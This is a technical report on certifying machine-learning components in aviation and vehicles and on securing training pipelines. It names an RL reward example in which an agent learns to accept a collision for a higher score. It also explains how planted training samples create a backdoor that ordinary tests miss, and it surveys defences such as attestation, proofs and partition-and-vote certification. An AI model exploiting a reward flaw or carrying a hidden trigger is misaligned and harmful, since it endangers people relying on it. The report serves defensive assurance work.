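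The draft standard ED-324 leaves coding to DO-178C and electronics design to its hardware counterpart, DO-254. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that neither can establish that the converted model is faithful to the original, because engineers can only assess this once they have put the pieces together. For example, one processor may scale the image while another runs the network, and each can pass its own tests even though slight differences in rounding or timing combine to change the answer. Engineers can check for this directly by feeding the same inputs to the trained model and the assembled component and comparing the outputs. They then measure performance, stability and robustness again on the target hardware.

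Finally, the component goes through the ordinary tests of the aircraft system, where its share of the risk has to fit the safety assessment. EASA also requires the component to record data in operation for monitoring and for accident investigators. If the manufacturer later switches to another processor, the old evidence does not automatically carry over, and an impact analysis has to establish which objectives it must meet again.

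### Guidance, proposals and a missing standard

Nearly all of these rules are still guidance or drafts. In its concept paper, EASA says the objectives are usable but not yet definitive. They become binding project by project. In April 2022 EASA issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a three-page special condition that directs applicants to the concept paper. A special condition is a requirement for a novel feature that the ordinary rules don't cover. Further details go into a certification review item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle a particular question. EASA will initially refuse any ML component with parts at level A or B.

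EASA is developing general rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications, including both supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that in September EASA had still not answered them and had yet to publish a second proposal, which would fit the general framework to aircraft, air traffic control and other domains.

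EASA is also extending its guidance to harder cases. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also adds Level 3, where the human user may be at a distance or absent. EASA is therefore exploring operations without a pilot, although it has not finished the rules for systems that assist one.

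The joint standard is further behind. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027. The delay is partly due to the size of the task, as SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot alone. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and that concern has proved reasonable.

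Besides stopping at level C, the first issue of ED-324 will cover only models trained offline on labelled data and then frozen. A developer could use it for a sign reader that brakes the aircraft, but not for one that steers an autonomous aircraft. EASA's proposed rules would cover unsupervised methods, but an applicant using one would have no agreed standard for meeting those rules. The working group has assigned information security to a separate report, so a developer could meet every learning-assurance objective in ED-324 without checking whether an attacker had tampered with the training data.

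### The FAA wants to measure the model

The FAA started from applications instead of general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes keeping existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate and beginning with low-risk uses, such as advisory functions at level D. Drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights would provide early experience. When an applicant needs a new method, it and the agency agree on one in an issue paper, the American equivalent of a certification review item.

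On this basis, the FAA objects to the draft standard's emphasis on process and wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the model itself. The table lists these characteristics, taken from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and its right-hand column applies each one to an imaginary system that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | A possible requirement for the altitude adviser |
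|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The suggestion matches the reference answer in a stated share of cases |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | No suggestion appears if the aircraft's weight is outside the permitted range |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | On new flights, poor suggestions waste no more than a stated amount of fuel on average |
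| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The limit on wasted fuel holds with a stated probability |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when an input changes slightly | An extra 100 kg of weight never moves the suggestion by more than one step |
| Data completeness | Modelling data cover all valid inputs | The data span every permitted combination of weight, wind and temperature |

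Unusually, the definition of unintended behaviour covers only outputs for inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), so a badly wrong answer inside the ODD counts as error. Average error can easily hide such an answer. If a sign reader is tested on the same number of pictures from each of 200 airports and fails on all those from one airport, it loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, but pilots at that airport get no help from it. Applicants would need error limits for separate conditions as well as for the average.

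The committee disputes that it neglects performance. In its August 2025 presentation to the FAA, it called the draft performance-based and noted that the draft scales its objectives to the effect of a failure on safety. A conventional hazard assessment still comes first, and a project whose failures are too severe for level C cannot use the standard. The committee also stated that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with accepted error rates, because a network that is allowed to miss 3% of signs can miss one and still count as correct, with no faulty line of code to report.

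A stronger argument for process evidence, which also applies to conventional software, is that tests only sample behaviour. No test set contains every picture of a sign, and a careful process is meant to give the reviewer some reason to believe that the model will perform as well on untested pictures.

The FAA also needs process evidence to interpret its own measurements. An error rate of 2% on the test set means little if near copies of the test pictures were in the training set, or if developers retrained the model until it passed. No one can detect either problem from the finished model and its score without also knowing how the developers split the data and how often they looked at the test set. The FAA can reasonably reject any component that measures poorly, however good its paperwork. Whether it can accept one that measures well but has missing paperwork depends on the component, and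 the first to go through the FAA's procedure was an unusually favourable case.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, proposed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude for an airliner. A conventional program can calculate this, but the calculation is demanding for a flight computer, so Collins replaced the program with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so a wrong answer has a minor effect and level D applies. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the fullest account of what followed. One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, so the account is largely the applicant's view.

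Collins began by submitting a white paper to the FAA that described the network's architecture, intended use and ODD. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how the engineers had selected them, and which tools and settings they had used for training. Test results were meant to show that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA evaluated this material within its existing framework and did not treat the network more leniently for being a small part of a larger program. It agreed with Collins on a means of compliance, which is an accepted way of showing that a product meets the regulations. An approved issue paper records the agreement and applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

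This gives Collins an agreed route to approval for the network. But an issue paper on a means of compliance does not approve equipment for service, and an applicant still has to produce the evidence for the product it wants to install.

The choice of function made the evidence much easier to get. The network replaces an existing calculation, which can supply the right answer for any input. Engineers can therefore generate as many labelled examples as they want, without cameras or human labellers, and fill gaps in the data. The inputs to such a calculation are typically a few physical quantities with known limits, such as weight, wind and temperature. If there are four inputs and the engineers choose 50 values across each range, they get 50⁴ = 6.25 million test points, and a computer can compare the network with the original program at every one.

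Even the unstable regions are fairly harmless. As an aircraft burns fuel and becomes lighter, its best altitude rises, say from 35,000 to 37,000 feet. The network may switch too early or too late, but near the switching point the aircraft burns almost the same amount of fuel at either altitude, so a wrong choice wastes little. A suggestion above the altitude that the aircraft can hold safely would matter more, but a conventional check after the network can block it.

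For this kind of component, the FAA's preference for measuring the model is persuasive. With enough test points, it hardly matters how the engineers arrived at the weights. The sign reader, however, has no reference program that gives the right answer for every picture, and its inputs are images with thousands of pixels instead of four numbers. The Collins agreement shows that the FAA will accept a neural network at level D when engineers can check it against a better reference. It does little to settle the harder question of image recognition at level C.

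### Did EASA's first approvals follow?

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named a runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) as the likely first candidate, with traffic detection to follow.

Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, has developed such a system. It warns pilots during landing if the aircraft may be unable to stop on the remaining runway, and it never takes control. In December 2025 ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, issued a special condition on AI for the system's approval. ANAC states that the system uses frozen neural networks of a simple, fully connected type, chosen because they calculate quickly and accurately with little memory. In July 2026 EASA approved Embraer's ROAAS for the E-Jet E2 airliners (AIN, *Runway Overrun System Approved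 for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, 2026; Le Journal de l'Aviation, *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*, 2026).

Neither report mentions neural networks, and ANAC did not name the aircraft covered by its special condition. The system's name is weak evidence that it uses ML, since engineers can also build an overrun alert with conventional software. Embraer also fits a ROAAS to its Praetor 600E business jet, which Brazilian, American and European authorities have certified, according to AVweb's *Praetor 600E Receives Triple Certification*. The E2 approval is therefore likely to be the first, or one of the first, that EASA has given to an ML component, but this lacks confirmation from EASA.

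If the E2 system does contain the networks that ANAC described, it resembles the Collins adviser. Its inputs include speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition, and the underlying question is one of physics. At a constant deceleration a, an aircraft that touches down at speed v needs a distance of

d = v² ÷ 2a

to stop. At 70 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1,225 metres. A touchdown 10% faster needs 1,482 metres. A real system has to handle wind, changing brake force and the part of the landing before touchdown, but engineers can still compute good reference answers and compare the network with them.

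The test case for image recognition was Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to find other aircraft and was aiming for level C. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that in mid-2025 the FAA and EASA were examining the detector together and had completed two of four audits, and that the company expected certification by the end of the year. Later in 2025 AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. No approval of the detector appears to have been announced since. Networks that replace a calculation have been approved sooner than this one, which has to recognise things. That order fits the difficulty of producing the evidence, though a delay in one company's project can have many causes.

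### AMLAS: arguing that the evidence is enough

Aviation's objectives specify what evidence an applicant needs to produce, but leave largely implicit why the evidence as a whole should convince anyone that the component is safe. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, makes that reasoning the main product. Developers work through six stages and write part of an assurance case in each.

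Developers begin with scoping, in which they take the safety requirements that the system's engineers have allocated to the ML component and describe the environment where those requirements apply. They then translate these into requirements that a model can meet. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the system may need to recognise from 50 metres away that someone is about to cross. The model's requirements would then set limits on missed detections and errors in position, and these limits would have to hold in different light and for people in different postures. In the argument for this stage, developers have to explain why a model that met those requirements would let the car stop in time.

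The data stage covers whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the safety requirements. Model learning covers how developers chose the model, trained it and tested it internally. Verification is a separate stage of testing on data that the development team has not seen. In the last stage, deployment, engineers integrate the model into the system and show that the system still meets the safety requirements, even when the model gives a wrong output.

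The AMLAS stages closely match the steps of the W, and the ED-324 committee drew on AMLAS when it designed its own lifecycle. The two approaches differ in how an assessor uses the result. An assessor with a list of objectives checks whether the applicant has met each one, while an assessor with an assurance case can challenge a particular link in the argument, such as the claim that 93% accuracy on single pictures is enough because the car sees many pictures before it has to brake. That claim fails if the errors persist from one picture to the next, as they would for a pedestrian in an unusual costume. An assessor whose list only requires a measured accuracy might never consider this problem.

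A corresponding weakness of AMLAS is that it sets no minimum accuracy and has no equivalent of levels A to E to specify how much evidence is enough. A skilled writer can make a persuasive case from thin evidence, and a company arguing for its own product has an incentive to do so. AMLAS is therefore most useful when the assessor has the expertise and independence to reject an argument.

### Road vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800

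In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in safety-related functions of road vehicles. It combines an AI lifecycle with a safety argument. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less consensus.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 deals with hazards in a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see into a low sun. Trained models often fail in this second way. For example, a network can mistake a white lorry for sky even when every weight has the value that training gave it and the processor calculates correctly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds of problem in AI components and adds guidance on deriving safety requirements,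 managing data, verifying the model and monitoring it after release. The developer combines the results in an assurance argument.

ISO/PAS 8800 closely resembles AMLAS, but it connects the argument to procedures that carmakers already follow. For example, ISO 26262 has its own scale of rigour, from A to D, with D as the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. Engineers also have to relate the model's limits to the driving situations they analyse under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe a universal error rate, so two manufacturers could follow it and justify different thresholds for detecting pedestrians.

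The most likely legal use of ISO/PAS 8800 is to support the assurance case that the new UN rules on automated driving require. Following it does not in itself give a manufacturer permission to sell a car. An approval authority could accept the method and still find the argument for a particular car unconvincing. In the United States, no authority approves a car model before sale, so the argument might not be challenged until a defect investigation or a court case.

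### Reinforcement learning has no data set to inspect

AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and the W all work best when developers can examine a body of data before training, but in reinforcement learning there may be none. The program, usually called an agent, tries actions in an environment, often a simulator, and receives rewards. It learns from the results, so each change in its behaviour also changes the data it learns from next.

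AMLAS-RL, published in 2025, extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning agents. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding with anything. The developers of such a vehicle have to justify the simulator, including how its friction, sensors and obstacles compare with the real ones, because they can't show in advance that a data set is complete and correctly labelled. They also have to show that the agent encountered dangerous situations often enough during training to learn from them.

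Developers also need to justify the reward, which plays much of the role that labels play in supervised learning. Suppose the vehicle earns 100 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per second and 10 points per collision. A safe route takes 40 seconds and scores 60. A shorter route takes 25 seconds, includes one light collision and scores 65. An agent that learns perfectly will choose the shorter route. Raising the penalty to 20 points reverses the choice here, but the developers would have to show that no other layout of obstacles lets a route with a collision outscore every safe route.

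Verification also changes. Testers can check a sign reader one picture at a time, but they have to judge a driving agent over whole journeys, because an early decision can put it in a position from which no later decision avoids a crash. AMLAS-RL makes the process iterative for reasons like this. When a test uncovers dangerous behavior, the developers may have to revise the reward, the simulator or the safety requirements, retrain the agent, and rebuild every part of the argument that relied on the old one.

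Aviation's rules do not yet fully cover reinforcement learning. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 includes it, but the first issue of ED-324 excludes it, and EUROCAE's analysis of the gaps is not due until June 2027.

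## What can be attested about the security of a training pipeline?

Learning assurance is meant to catch mistakes, but an attacker can choose errors that the developers' tests will not reveal. Suppose someone slips 200 pictures into the training set of the airport-sign reader, each showing a "do not enter" sign with a small yellow sticker and labelled "no sign". The trained network may miss every stickered sign and read all the others correctly. If no sign in the test set has a sticker, the measured accuracy stays the same. Because ordinary tests can miss this kind of flaw, called a backdoor, developers have to protect the pipeline itself and be able to show that they did.

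A security certificate for the pipeline would have to cover everything that can change the weights, and also the finished file:

| Part of the pipeline | Example of tampering | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | A supplier mislabels signs that carry a sticker | Training used the data set that the developers approved |
| Training code and settings | A contractor stops training early to save money | The approved code ran to the end with the approved settings |
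| Base model | A download site serves an altered network | The developers started from the version they intended |
| Libraries and tools | An altered conversion tool changes some weights | The tools match the approved versions |
| Packaged model | Someone swaps the file before installation | The aircraft carries the file that the developers tested |

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) includes the developer among the possible attackers, along with companies that rent out computing power and sites that distribute models. A developer might leave a component out of its declaration, for example to get around a regulation. This matters for certification because the applicant supplies most of the evidence.

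### Separate certificates for data, process and model

Anisetti and colleagues, whose malware detector passed the data check but failed the process and model checks, also divide integrity certification into data, process and model. The data certificate would show that nobody can alter the training set, and the model certificate would show that the packaged model is tamper-proof. Their example of a process certificate would show that training included a specified hardening technique, which is closer to robustness than to integrity. A certificate showing that the approved code ran unaltered would be more useful.

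Anisetti and colleagues insist that a property's definition must include how it is checked. For the malware detector, "absence of poisoned samples" meant that one detection technique had flagged none, so the certificate was only as good as that technique. Integrity is a separate property, because a data set that hasn't changed since it arrived can have been poisoned before then.

An authority could issue the three certificates separately or merge them under a rule fixed in advance. For security, it is sensible to fail the merged certificate if any of the three fails, since an attacker needs only one weak point. The scheme does not yet cover pipelines that feed into other pipelines, which Anisetti and colleagues leave to future work. Even the malware detector needs this coverage, because part of its training data consists of synthetic samples generated by another model.

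### Signed provenance records

Most integrity evidence starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single label in a data set gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature on the hash shows who vouched for the file.

Atlas, the system that Spoczynski and colleagues built, produces a signed record at each step of the pipeline. In simplified form, the record of step k is

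rₖ = Sign(h(inputs), h(outputs), h(rₖ₋₁), details of the system)

where h is the hash function. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or replace a step without breaking the chain. Atlas stores the records in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. A verifier checks the signatures, compares the hashes with known good values, confirms that the recorded operations ran as expected, and follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires.

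The verifier has to trust the operator of the log, the makers of the hardware, the people who manage the signing keys and whoever supplied the known good values. If that supplier computed the hash from a data set that was already poisoned, a match shows only that the poisoned data has not changed.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a search-ranking program built on base models with about two billion parameters. In preliminary tests, Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%. Atlas runs the pipeline code in a protected virtual machine, but the prototype does not extend that protection to graphics processors (GPUs), which perform most of the computation in training large models.

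### Attestation by trusted hardware

A signed record is reliable only if the program that writes it is. A dishonest developer could train on one data set and sign the hash of another. Trusted hardware makes this harder by running the program in an enclave, a protected area of a processor designed to stop even the computer's owner from altering it. The processor hashes the code as it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip.

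*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used Intel's SGX enclaves to attest training in this way. The enclave hashes the data set and the configuration, trains the model, hashes the result and signs all the hashes together. The models ranged from 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, and all ran on CPUs, without GPUs. The longest job, a classifier of film reviews, trained for 59 hours, of which hashing and signing took about an eighth of a second. Training overhead was highest on the smallest model, at 0.32%.

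These percentages exclude the enclave's overhead, because the baseline runs also used an enclave. Spoczynski and colleagues cite other researchers' measurements showing that this overhead is below 10% for fine-tuning Llama 2.

Hardware can also attest that a particular model gave a particular answer. For small models, this adds a lot of time relative to the time the model itself takes. The smallest one took 0.75 milliseconds to load its input, answer and store the output, and attestation added about 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues reduced the added time to 0.88 milliseconds by attesting a signing key once and reusing it. They list this overhead as 1.17%, but their times give 117%. For a sign reader that takes ten pictures a second, either delay would fit within the 100 milliseconds per picture, if the avionics had such hardware and the network left enough time.

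Large models raise two further problems, because they need GPUs and their training data don't fit in protected memory. If the data stay on an ordinary disk, a dishonest owner can give the enclave one version to hash and another to train on. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100, a GPU that can attest its own configuration.

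To prevent a switch of data, PAL*M hashes each record at the moment training reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, so the combined hash must not depend on the order. PAL*M therefore multiplies the individual hashes:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i and q is a very large prime. In a toy version with q = 11 and three hashes of 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The remainder is the same whatever order the records arrive in. If someone replaces the third record and its hash becomes 8, the remainder changes to 10. Including the position in each hash also reveals whether someone has swapped two records.

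Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, so the relative slowdown depends on how much other work each record needs. Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes instead of 401. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the largest model in the tests, took 1.4% longer. Preparing a data set took 60% longer, because this job does little other work on each record. As with Laminator, the comparison leaves out the overhead of the protected machine.

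Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to check that their protocol resists forged and replayed attestations. They assume that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described, and they exclude physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory bus. This is a serious gap if an applicant trains on its own servers, because the company being checked then has physical access to the machine. Training at a data centre with no stake in the approval would reduce the risk. Leaked keys are another weakness, because anyone who has an attestation key can sign false attestations. Researchers extracted such keys from SGX in 2018.

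### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a computation is correct without revealing the private data or the weights. The developer first publishes commitments, which fix the data and the model without disclosing them. The developer then translates the training run into equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not a chip maker.

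Proving takes much longer, because the proof has to cover the arithmetic of every training step. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove.

Researchers have therefore turned to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights, the addition can be two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that all three parts of each fine-tuning step were carried out correctly: running the model, calculating how the added weights should change, and changing them. The paper reports tests on models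 of up to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof takes the base model as given, so it doesn't show how somebody else trained that model.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final check that takes less than 0.2 seconds. One pass through the larger data set of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, would take 3,125 steps, or 15 to 27 hours of proving if the steps ran one after another. The description of the set-up gives the batch size and hardware but not the base model, so the times are hard to compare with those from other work.

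The system can also prove that training complied with a quota, such as a limit on the share of medical examples. But the proof relies on the examples' tags, so it is still valid if a medical text has the wrong tag.

Proof systems work with whole numbers and approximate some functions. Akgül and colleagues report that this makes their models 2 to 3% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The proof covers the model produced with this approximate arithmetic, so a developer who trains a slightly better model in the ordinary way cannot transfer the proof to it.

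Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the developer proves the model's score on that data. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot adjust the model after seeing the test. This would have helped with the sign reader, whose developers alternated between testing and retraining until it passed. The method does not stop a developer from submitting one model after another, so an authority would have to count the attempts and use new test data each time.

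Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens (word pieces). They added up benchmarks of the main operations, run on synthetic data, to get this figure. If each text needs its own proof, a test with 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours.

For the small networks that aviation authorities have dealt with so far, a simpler check is to ask for the data, code and random seed under a confidentiality agreement and repeat the training. Some differences between processors can change the result slightly, but researchers have developed methods to control them. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when a supplier, perhaps the maker of a commercial base model, will not show its data or weights even to the regulator.

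### A faithful record of bad data

Suppose now that the supplier added the 200 stickered signs before the developers received the data. The aircraft then has a backdoor, even though all three kinds of evidence are accurate. The hashes in the Atlas records match because nobody has changed the data since delivery, the enclave correctly attests that training used this data set, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run is valid.

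Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that attestation guarantees "the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any single record. An enclave can attest that a program for this technique ran, but if the program has a bug, the model may not have that protection. They rely on certificates from outside organisations for the quality of data. Somebody therefore still has to examine the pictures and judge whether they are fit for use, or provide a different kind of proof that a limited number of bad ones could not have changed the model's answers.

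Attesting to the security of a training pipeline also doesn't show that the model will behave safely. A network trained with code and data that nobody has tampered with can still misread signs in fog. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates are evidence about one stated property, not a broader guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for use.

Integrity evidence is still worth having because the rest of the approval depends on it. Reviewers may spend months checking a data set for completeness and correct labels, but that work is of little use if the installed model was trained on a different one. Provenance records also let engineers find every model that used a supplier's pictures if those pictures turn out to be poisoned.

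### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, the article does not apply yet.

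Article 15 lists the attacks but does not prescribe how to prove that a system resists them, so a provider could rely on access controls and written procedures without producing a signed record of training. The cybersecurity clause is also aimed at outsiders. If a provider trains on different data from those it declared, that falls mainly under the Act's documentation rules. Attestation could add the most here, because an assessor who reads only the documents is unlikely to notice the discrepancy.

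prEN 18282, the European standard meant to fill in the details, is still a draft. Its published scope closely follows Article 15's list of attacks, and the standard is intended to provide objective criteria for decisions. It excludes conventional cybersecurity and is not specific to any sector, according to the German standards institute's project page. The public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian standards body.

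The first edition of prEN 18282 may appear with known objections unresolved. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, companies could gain a presumption of conformity from a text that the committee is already revising.

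ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has already finished its own standard, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to end of life, and names data poisoning among the risks (ETSI, 2026). It covers deep neural networks, including generative AI. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company can follow the standard as good practice, but that gives it no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

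Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, is another possible route. A laboratory tests a specific version of a product against the maker's written security claims. The EU has based a cybersecurity certification scheme on it. Under the AI Act, a certificate from an EU scheme can count towards compliance with Article 15 once the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference, but only for the requirements the certificate covers. Common Criteria suits the parts around a model, such as the chip that stores the signing key or the program that checks the model file before loading it. Evaluating those parts could establish that nobody can replace the sign reader's weights on the aircraft, but it would not cover the pictures used to train the model.

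## Can training be proved to resist tampered data?

If the training data already contained the 200 stickered signs when it arrived, provenance records and attestation will only confirm that the developers trained on them. A poisoning certificate covers this case because it is a proof that tampering within stated limits could not have changed the model's answers, whichever samples it affected.

### The guarantee

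Let D be the training data, M the training procedure and T(D) the collection of all data sets that permitted tampering could produce from D. The certificate proves that

P(M(D′)) holds for every D′ in T(D)

where P is a property of the trained model. P can concern a single prediction, such as "this picture gets the label 'do not enter'". It can also concern the whole model, such as a limit on its average error. T(D) has to specify both how many samples an attacker may alter and how. Changing 20 labels is a weaker attack than inserting 20 pictures of the attacker's choice.

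In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) distinguish predictions that are certified stable, which no permitted tampering could change, from those that are certified correct, which are also right. A stable prediction can still be wrong, for example when a network misreads a sign in fog and would misread it the same way after any permitted tampering. Most papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test samples that the model gets right and would still get right after any permitted tampering.

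### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each part and takes a majority vote. A hash of each sample determines its part. Because the hash depends only on the sample itself, inserting or removing one sample cannot move any others to a different part. Each such change therefore affects only one network and at most one vote.

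Suppose 50 networks look at a picture, and 32 vote for "do not enter" and 18 for "no sign". Each change to the data can move one vote and so cut the lead by two. After six changes, the vote is at worst 26 to 24. A seventh could produce a tie, and the outcome would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. Six changes are safe under any rule, which gives the general formula

r = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − 1) ÷ 2⌋

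where the brackets mean rounding down. Replacing a picture counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the same vote withstands only three replacements.

The proof assumes that a single bad sample gives the attacker full control of a network, so it doesn't depend on how the attack works. It also applies when the developers' data have already been tampered with. If up to six pictures were inserted, the 32 to 18 vote proves that the ensemble would have given the same answer without them.

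Two hundred stickered signs far exceed this limit. Even a unanimous vote of 50 networks withstands only 24 changes, and withstanding 200 would take at least 401 networks. The sign reader's synthetic data set had 350 images left after its developers set aside the test images, so some of those networks would have nothing to train on.

The guarantee also differs from picture to picture. A vote of 45 to 5 withstands 19 changes, but a vote of 27 to 23 withstands only one. The ensemble can calculate this margin in operation and ignore a sign if the margin is too small, but before approval the developers can only report how many of their test pictures reached a given margin.

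### What the vote costs in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of inserted or removed samples at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Training data | Networks | Accuracy without tampering | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
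| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Adding networks raises the largest possible margin, but leaves each network less data to learn from. On the traffic signs, going from 50 to 100 networks made both accuracy and the guarantee much worse. Twenty changes are about 0.05% of that training set, while Sosnin and colleagues cite research in which tampering with 1% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in a lane detector.

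A better voting rule helps a little. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), every network votes again between the two leading classes, including networks that first voted for another class. With the training data split into 50 parts and 32 networks trained on each part (1,600 networks in total), certified accuracy on the traffic signs was 58% against 20 changes to the training data.

Accuracy falls much more on a harder task. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for three networks trained on separate parts of the data and voting, and 18.3% for 16. With 16 networks, developers would lose about two thirds of their accuracy, and even a unanimous vote would withstand only seven changed samples out of more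 than a million.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many networks a data set can support by dividing its size by the number of samples that one adequate network needs. If a sign reader needs 10,000 pictures and a company has 500,000, the company can train about 50 networks. Someone will probably improve the voting rules again, but the remaining gains may be small. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data. If the conjecture is true, large gains would have to come from networks that need fewer samples.

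Training needs fewer samples if more of the data can be trusted. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images. All the networks can then learn general visual features from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the networks. With 400 networks, accuracy on the traffic signs was 95.8%, and certified accuracy stayed at or above 50% for up to 176 changed labels.

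Voting can also help against attacks too large for the proof. Wang and Feizi put a black square on 32 training images and gave them a false label. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single network and 23% against a vote of 16. But it succeeded more than 99% of the time against both when they altered 3,843 images.

### Voting with language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the idea to a one-billion-parameter language model that chooses a software tool to carry out a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different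 valid tool. The highest possible figure with 500 models voting is about 250.

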